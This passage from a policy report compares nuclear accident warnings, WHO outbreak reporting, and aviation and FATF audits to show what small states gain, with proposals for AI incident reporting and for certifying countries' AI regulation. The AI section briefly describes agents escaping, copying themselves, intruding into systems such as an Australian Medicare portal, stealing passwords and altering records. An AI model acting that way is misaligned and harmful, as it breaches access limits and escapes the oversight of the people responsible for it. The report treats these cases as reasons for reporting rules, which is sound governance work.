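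South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in sequencing viruses. Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the variant was already in Europe when the bans began. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month. By then tourism businesses in southern Africa had lost much of their summer season, and nobody compensated them.

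Governments that impose bans say they need time to prepare before they know how dangerous a disease is. That argument is reasonable in the first days, when waiting for evidence could let an outbreak in, but weaker once the virus has arrived. Under the health regulations, restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice must be based on scientific evidence and be no stricter than necessary. But if a country ignores this, WHO can't fine it or order it to reopen its border.

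Much the same thing happened to Uganda in 2026. It confirmed its first Ebola case on 15 May and announced it the same day. WHO advised all countries against travel restrictions, saying they were usually a result of fear and pushed people towards unmonitored border crossings. The United States nevertheless barred travellers who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, though WHO's mid-May report listed no cases in South Sudan. IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026) reports that the order was initially for 30 days and that officials later extended it to permanent residents of the United States.

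Both rich and poorer countries reacted. Canada, India, Thailand and Kenya were among those that increased screening or temporarily restricted entry, and Kenya later had its own cases.

WHO's director general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, visited Kampala in June and asked governments to reconsider their restrictions because Uganda was reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Uganda called the restrictions unfair. By late July it had gone a month without a new confirmed case and all 836 known contacts had completed monitoring, but the American entry restriction still applied. The African Union's health agency argues in Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026) that countries which detect outbreaks early and report them openly deserve recognition and support.

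It's hard to say how much these penalties discourage reporting. Uganda reported at once although it had seen what happened to its southern neighbours, so bans clearly don't stop every government from reporting. But when an official waits another week for a second test, there is no record of whether fear of a ban caused the delay. Governments are probably most likely to hold back a report when their country depends on tourism or on one export and the first cases are ambiguous.

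### New rules up to December 2026

WHO's members amended the health regulations in June 2024. The amendments, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for outbreaks that threaten to overwhelm health systems in many countries. In May 2026, Tedros declared the Ebola outbreak an international emergency but not a pandemic one, according to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026).

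The amendments also set up an arrangement to help developing countries find money for core capacities. This responds to the oldest complaint about the regulations, but it still relies on donors. The amendments do not compensate a country that loses trade by reporting an outbreak. The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement.

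A separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, would extend Indonesia's bargain to other diseases. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025 but left the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, for later. No country can sign the agreement until members adopt the annex. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to about 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026), a Brazilian report, says WHO would distribute them according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. Manufacturers would donate at least half of that share and offer WHO the rest at affordable prices.

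The annex was due in May 2026, but WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that its members needed more time. They now aim to finish by May 2027.

- Contracts: at September's talks nearly all the regional groups that spoke wanted binding contracts with manufacturers, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*.
- Control of samples and data: the African Group proposes that states or regions keep control of them. A manufacturer would have to sign one agreement with the country or regional centre to get access, and another with WHO on sharing benefits, as described in UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.
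- Scope: negotiators disagree about which pathogens the system should cover and whether to leave out influenza, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network.

A two-week round of negotiations ended on 13 November without a final text. Negotiators said they had made significant progress on access and benefits and planned further rounds in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). As of December 2026, the agreement therefore still gives no country a right to any doses.

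The African Group's proposal applies what Indonesia learned. Once a laboratory abroad has a virus's genetic sequence, anyone can copy it and the country that found it has nothing left to bargain with. By asking manufacturers to sign before they receive the sequence, African governments would keep their leverage until they had a commitment. The risk is that if a company and a ministry argued over terms for three weeks at the start of an outbreak, people would die waiting for a test or vaccine.

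### The two regimes under the five tests

The two regimes give a small, poor state without reactors quite different things.

| Test | Nuclear accident warnings | Disease reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A claim to prompt notice if radiation may reach it | Notices through WHO, which can also follow up unofficial reports |
| Technical means | Can ask for help with monitoring and after an accident | Must build laboratories and surveillance, often without enough money |
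| Authority | Controls its own food, water and borders; can't penalise the state that had the accident | Controls its own borders; can't stop others from closing theirs |
| A say in the rules | Can propose amendments, which need two-thirds of all parties | One vote in WHO's assembly, and a large bloc to vote with |
| Room to differ | Few duties to depart from; can leave with a year's notice | Can reject amendments, but must report and build capacities |

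The nuclear rules place most duties on countries with reactors, so a country without them receives warnings and owes very little in return. Under the disease rules, the same country is a source of danger to others as well as a possible victim, so it has more duties and more to lose. It also has more to bargain with, as Indonesia found.

Neither the nuclear nor the disease warning regime gives a third country power over the party that caused the harm. The Soviet Union paid nothing to the countries that destroyed contaminated food after Chernobyl, and the 1986 treaties did not create a right to compensation.

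### When a foreign company holds the information

An AI incident that starts in a developer's laboratory resembles a reactor accident more than an outbreak, because the danger comes from a known facility in one country and may harm people in another who had no part in running it. The notification treaty could be adapted to AI fairly directly, starting with its rules on what a notification must contain.

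| In a nuclear notice | A possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the agent got in, to which systems, and what it did |
| Facility involved | Developer, model and version |
| Cause and likely development | How it escaped, and whether it is still running or has copied itself |
| What was released, and how much | Files and passwords taken, records altered |
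| Weather that will carry the release | Networks and shared products through which it could spread |
| Protective measures | What the developer has done, and what others should do now |

A developer may know better than a reactor's operator who is in danger, because the agent's logs list the systems it contacted. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's logs pointed to one Australian portal. Under a rule like the nuclear one, the United States would have had to warn Australia as soon as it learned of the intrusion, however small, if the intrusion might have affected safety there. The US–China channel creates no such duty to the country where the harm occurs.

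The comparison does not hold for how a government learns of an accident. A government usually learns quickly of a serious reactor accident because it licenses the plant and often has inspectors there. It has no comparable access to AI laboratories, so a treaty, like the US–China channel, would work only if each government required its own companies to report incidents.

A state can also stay silent about an AI incident more easily than about a nuclear accident. A detector at a Swedish power station revealed the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union disclosed it. An AI agent may leave only a few lines in a server log, which can be deleted and look like an ordinary intrusion. The nuclear treaty provides for help with monitoring, and an equivalent for AI could reduce this problem for third countries. An institute with experience of such agents could publish descriptions of the traces they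 leave and help smaller states search for them.

South Africa and Uganda lost travel and trade after reporting outbreaks, whereas an AI developer that reports a problem may itself face an inquiry, a fine and lost customers. A developer is easier to pressure than a sovereign state, because its home government can penalise it for keeping quiet. But if companies are punished as heavily for reporting a problem as for hiding it, they have less reason to look closely at their own logs.

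A third country that reports an AI incident could also suffer for it. Suppose Kenya discloses that an AI agent has got into its customs system. Its neighbours might disconnect their own systems, and ships would wait in Mombasa while officials exchanged paper forms. An agreement could call on members to limit such measures to the affected system, give their reasons within two days and offer the reporting country technical help. The health regulations already call for evidence and reasons, but countries have often ignored those provisions, so the offer of help would probably encourage reporting more than the other two terms.

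*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes a standard definition of a critical AI incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours. The definition would cover stolen model weights, harmful cyberattacks by autonomous systems, failed biological safeguards and loss of control. The piece argues that 72 hours would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health.

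A 72-hour limit roughly matches the health rules, which give countries 48 hours to assess an event and 24 more to report it. The nuclear treaty requires notice "forthwith". Under a 72-hour limit, the Soviet Union's announcement of the Chernobyl accident would have been on time, with about four hours to spare. The limit would also be slow for AI agents, which can copy themselves or attack another server in minutes. A short first message within hours, with details to follow, would be closer to the nuclear model and wouldn't force a company to explain an event before it understood it. Governments' duties to warn one another about reactor accidents and outbreaks both rest on binding international rules, although the piece says these industries did not wait for international treaties.

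Indonesia's strategy is harder to copy. It worked because vaccine makers needed virus samples that only the affected countries could supply, and they needed new ones as the virus changed. Developers usually hold the best evidence about their own closed models, so a third country has little to withhold. It has more when an open-weight model fails on local computers, because the developer has no logs of the failure. Speakers of a local language may also be the only people who can show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in that language.

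Third countries could pool this evidence in a regional registry that immediately warned the public about every dangerous fault but released the detailed records only to developers that signed a contract. The contract might require a developer to repair the fault in every member state, let members' testers check the repair, and warn members about later incidents. This would keep the African Group's idea of requiring a signature before access, while avoiding much of the danger of delay because public warnings would never depend on a signature. It would work only while the records were worth more to the developer than the cost of keeping its promises, which might not be the case for a language with a million speakers and few paying customers.

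## Outside audits in aviation and money-laundering control

Foreign experts evaluate a country's health system only by invitation, and a low score brings no penalty. In civil aviation and money-laundering control, outsiders also grade a country's regulators and publish the results, but a bad grade can keep the country's airlines off new routes or make foreign banks wary of customers from that country. Both regimes have pushed governments to write laws and train inspectors. The aviation regime gives the graded country more say in the rules and does less harm to people who had no part in the failure.

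### Rules that nearly every state helps write

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the safety standards for international flying. The standards form annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention and cover subjects such as pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation. Every three years, the full membership elects 36 states to ICAO's Council. The Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, but a majority of all members can reject them.

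A state that can't or won't follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own practice differs, and ICAO informs the other members. This is called filing a difference. Suppose a standard requires some pilots to have a medical examination every six months, but an island state with one qualified doctor examines them once a year. The island can file a difference and remain a member. But other states don't have to recognise licences issued under rules weaker than ICAO's minimum, so they could refuse to let the island's pilots fly in.

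### Scoring the regulator

ICAO has run a safety audit programme since 1999. Its auditors assess how well a government supervises aviation, not how safe each airline is. They look for eight "critical elements", which FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a page from the American aviation regulator, lists as:

- aviation legislation;
- specific operating regulations;
- a state body that oversees safety;
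- qualified technical staff;
- technical guidance, tools and safety information;
- licensing and certification;
- surveillance;
- the resolution of safety concerns.

The auditors work through several hundred questions, and the state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that they mark as satisfactory. Anyone can compare a country's scores with the world average on ICAO's website.

An average score can hide a dangerous weakness, so the scores for separate areas matter more. In its 2023 audit, Nigeria scored 90 percent for legislation but only 62 percent for operations, according to the newspaper Daily Trust. Good laws may do little for passengers if the regulator has too few people to inspect airlines. Scores can also improve quickly, as South Africa's did between 2023, when it was 91.23 percent, and April 2026, when it reached a preliminary 95.12 percent, the eighth-highest in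 the world, according to the law firm Deneys.

If the auditors find that a state's oversight is too weak to enforce the standards, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern". As ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains, such a concern doesn't necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe. ICAO can't ground aircraft, so other governments decide what to do about the finding.

### The American rating

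The United States began grading foreign aviation regulators in 1992, seven years before ICAO's programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges them by ICAO's standards and puts countries that meet those standards in Category 1. A country goes in Category 2 if it lacks the necessary laws, or if its regulator falls short in areas such as expertise, record keeping or inspections.

Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The rating applies to every airline in the country, however well run, so the airlines have a strong reason to press their government for a better regulator.

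The FAA has downgraded Mexico twice. The first downgrade, in July 2010, lasted four months. The second came in May 2021, after a new assessment. Mexican airlines then couldn't open new routes to the United States as travel recovered from the pandemic, while American airlines could expand in Mexico. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023, and its regulator addressed the deficiencies with technical help from the FAA. Mexico regained Category 1 that September, almost 28 months after losing it.

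The second downgrade suggests that the fixes made in 2010 did not last. The 2023 upgrade shows that the FAA found Mexico's regulator compliant, but not that flying became safer. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that one country's record over two years could hardly show an improvement.

Small states go through the same process with fewer staff. The FAA assessed Costa Rica in October 2018, discussed the results with its officials in February and downgraded it in May, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019). Costa Rica had held Category 1 since 1996 and had regained it by April 2025. The FAA's list for that month, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), rates six Eastern Caribbean states together, in Category 2, because they share one regulator. Sharing saves each island the cost of its own inspectors, but a failure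 at the joint agency lowers the rating of all six.

The FAA grades only some countries. Its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) set out a policy of removing countries from the program if none of their airlines fly to the United States or share flight numbers with American carriers. These countries therefore don't carry a bad grade for a service they don't offer.

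### Forty members and two hundred jurisdictions

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. About 40 members write its recommendations, but FATF and its regional partner bodies assess more than 200 jurisdictions against them. One recommendation is that each country have an agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

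*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank study, describes how an FATF evaluation works. A team of about five legal, financial and law enforcement experts reviews the country's laws and then visits for about ten working days. The country can comment on the draft report over at least the next 27 weeks, but FATF's plenary meeting makes the final decision. The evaluators grade both the laws and how well they work in practice. The round of evaluations that began in late 2025 puts more weight on practice.

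A country with serious weaknesses may go on the grey list, which FATF updates three times a year. Its government agrees to an action plan, and experts from other countries advise on it and assess progress. FATF removes the country once it has completed the plan and inspectors have visited to confirm the changes. The separate blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two and for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

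Poor countries used to be put on FATF's grey list more easily than their importance to world finance justified. FATF has since changed its review criteria to give priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion (FATF 2024). It now reviews one of the UN's least developed countries only if that country poses a significant risk, and can first give it two years to make progress. FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next round.

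### What a listing costs

A foreign bank may find it cheaper to drop customers in a grey-listed country than to investigate them, and investors may treat the list as a quick guide to risk. This can happen even though FATF doesn't fine anyone. Grey-listing also doesn't require banks to run extra checks on every customer from the country, as The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* explains.

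*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimated the damage from grey-listing using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. The data covered 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, but gaps reduced the main sample to 81, of which FATF had grey-listed 28.

The difficulty was to separate the effect of the listing from other troubles. A country with a falling credit rating might lose investment and be more likely to go on the list, even if the list itself did nothing. Kida and Paetzold therefore used a method called double-selection lasso on 2,842 candidate variables:

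1. An algorithm picks the variables that best predict capital inflows.
2. It then picks those that best predict a listing.
3. An ordinary regression includes every variable chosen in either step and estimates what the listing adds.

In simplified form, the final equation is:

*capital inflow = β × listing + selected variables + country effect + error*

The listing variable equals 1 from three quarters before FATF's announcement to three quarters after it, and β measures the effect of listing on inflows. Inflows fell by an estimated 7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 percent of GDP.

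These are percentages of quarterly GDP, so the result is easy to exaggerate. A country that produces $10 billion a quarter would lose $760 million in each quarter of that period, and each quarter's loss would equal 1.9 percent of a year's output. That is still a large loss, since only about one in four emerging and developing countries had a worse quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

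The estimate also depends on rather few cases, since only 0.7 percent of the observations come from periods around a listing. The estimated fall shrank to 4.8 percent when Kida and Paetzold counted only one quarter on each side of the announcement, and grew to 8.2 percent when they counted four. They dropped the following year's data to keep the aftermath from distorting the result, so their main estimate doesn't show how long the damage lasts.

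Earlier studies disagreed about whether listing had any effect. Two studies of cross-border banking found no consistent fall in inflows, while a study of payment messages found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments. Lagarda and Verastegui's later work finds an effect in the same direction as Kida and Paetzold's, but much smaller.

| | Kida and Paetzold | Lagarda and Verastegui |
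|---|---|---|
| Countries in the sample | 81, of which 28 grey-listed | 86, of which 45 grey-listed |
| Period | 2000–2017 | 2000–2024, with gaps |
| Fall in inflows, as a share of quarterly GDP | 7.6 percent | 1.3–2.6 percent |
| Recovery after leaving the list | Not estimated | 40–70 percent |

Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden break at publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the list itself does harm, because a country's underlying weaknesses don't get worse on the day FATF publishes. Many banks update their automated risk ratings only when the official list appears. The incomplete recovery suggests that foreign banks are slower to return than to leave.

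Neither study shows whether listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui measured only formal flows, and some of the missing money may have moved through informal dealers or cryptocurrencies, where it would be harder to trace.

### Competent agencies or other states' priorities?

The best argument for listing is that governments under pressure build capacities they had neglected. In October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the DRC and Monaco from its grey list. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that the DRC had become better at identifying and investigating terrorist financing, and that Côte d'Ivoire had strengthened its cooperation with other countries. An investigator who has learned to trace payments to an armed group can also trace stolen public money. FATF argues that poor countries have the most to gain, because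 illicit flows take money from their schools and hospitals.

Critics, however, say that listing harms poor countries while making them comply only on paper. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute this argument to Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who describe developing economies caught in cycles of superficial compliance. Suppose a finance ministry has eight trained investigators working on customs fraud. If its action plan calls for more terrorist financing cases, it may have to move four of them, even if customs fraud costs its citizens more. Listing could also reduce the money available to hire others, since research cited by Lagarda and Verastegui associates listing with lower aid and lending.

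FATF's own results give the critics some support. Its president, Giles Thomson, said evaluators had rated 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness. This shows that decades of standards and evaluations have not produced effective systems in most of these countries, though it doesn't prove that the rules diverted staff, because the same countries might have done worse without them. In October FATF agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries so that those countries can start with the most important reforms.

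Critics also suspect that the list is hardest on weak states. Tom Keatinge of RUSI wants higher standards for the financial centres that handle much of the world's illicit money, as quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on disclosing who owns companies, but one such failure isn't enough for a listing. FATF does also scrutinise its own members. It has grey-listed South Africa and Türkiye, and in October 2026 it approved a new evaluation of the United States.

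### Why the aviation regime is easier to live with

A graded country has a better claim to have helped write the rules in aviation than in money-laundering control. It belongs to ICAO, helps elect the Council and can file a difference when its own rules depart from a standard. Most jurisdictions assessed against FATF's standards are not members and take part mainly through regional bodies. FATF has started to invite some of them as guests, who can object to a proposal but can't vote it down. According to FATF (2025), Jamaica and Nigeria first joined its meetings in October 2025, when Kenya was already attending.

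Both regimes offer some help to countries they rate poorly, but neither guarantees the money to fix the problems. The FAA gave Mexico technical assistance and promised foreign regulators more contact before and after assessments (FAA 2022). FATF's experts advise listed countries on where to use their limited resources. Advice is enough for Mexico or Monaco, which can pay for more inspectors, but it is much less useful to the DRC.

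The two systems differ most in their penalties. The American aviation penalty is limited to flights, and an airline knows in advance what it will lose. The penalty's force depends on access to one large market, much like the EU's power to make AI developers report incidents. The effects of grey-listing have no set limit, because thousands of banks and investors each decide how to react. If a London bank stops handling payments for a Ghanaian cocoa exporter, the exporter can't appeal to FATF, which never told the bank to stop. States outside the group that sets nuclear export conditions have a similar problem when a supplier declines to sell.

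For a small state outside FATF, the five tests give these results.

| Test | Aviation | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Audit scores for other states' regulators | Published evaluations and lists |
| Technical means | A detailed account of missing skills; some help to acquire them | Advice from foreign experts; little assured money for staff |
| Authority | Can ground its own airlines and refuse foreign ones that fall below the standards | Can regulate its own banks, but can't make foreign banks keep serving its citizens |
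| A say in the rules | A vote in ICAO, but none on the American rating | A voice through a regional body |
| Room to differ | Can file a difference, at the risk that others refuse its licences | No similar right; a country that falls too far short risks a listing |

### Certifying countries for AI

Several researchers want to grade states on AI in a similar way. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) offers the most detailed plan, modelled on ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of civilian AI meets minimum standards. National regulators would continue to deal with companies, which would make trade secrets easier to protect than if international inspectors did so.

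Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to adopt these bans to keep its own certificate. Governments often leave enforcement to others, but under this rule a government that failed to enforce the bans would put its own trade at risk.

Outside audits would appeal to third countries because an independent body would check the American and Chinese regulators. Kenya can't inspect a laboratory in California, but it could read an audit of the officials who do, as it can read ICAO's scores. Trager and colleagues also want states without frontier developers to have seats on the organisation's board. They suggest that the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff, so Kenya would get help with monitoring as well as a grade.

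The penalty is the weakest part of the plan because the threat would be most credible against the countries least likely to build a dangerous model. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, Kenya would have to ban goods that include American AI, and its banks and hospitals might have no good substitute. Members would be under great pressure to let the United States pass. Refusing to certify Malawi would barely affect the other members, but Malawi could lose access to chips and export markets.

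Who joins first also matters. Trager and colleagues suggest that a few states could begin and let others in later, which might be the only way to get an early agreement. But the founders would write the first standards, as FATF's members did, and latecomers would face trade barriers until they complied. Third countries would do better to ask for ICAO's arrangement, in which all members elect the states that adopt standards and can reject those standards.

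Other proposals put more weight on help or on consent. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe an organisation that would set standards, monitor countries and help them comply. They warn that future rules might restrict powerful AI in countries with inadequate regulation, so a poor country's access could depend on that help. In an earlier plan for an international AI organisation, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect states to be reluctant at first to hand over decisions.

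Auditors can also certify products instead of countries. Through international networks, countries recognise each other's accreditation bodies, the organisations that check certifiers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending these networks to AI. Suppose a certifier in Nairobi tests a hospital chatbot and Kenya's accreditation body vouches for the certifier. A buyer in Brazil could then accept the certificate without repeating the test. If the chatbot failed, its developer would lose sales, but nobody would penalise Kenya. The certifier would still need access to the product and a standard that both countries accept.

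Unofficial grading of countries has already begun. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sorts states into tiers from S down to D, partly by whether they have rules for AI agents and belong to accreditation networks. A low tier carries no penalty, but the grey list also carries none until banks and investors act on it. If cloud providers or insurers began to use such a ranking to decide whom to serve, a ministry in Malawi could face consequences from a grade its government had never agreed to and could not appeal. States would be better protected if whoever published a grade had to show the state concerned the evidence first, correct mistakes and say what help was available. Rules for the companies that use the grade would matter even more. For example, they could require a company to assess each customer before cutting off a whole country.
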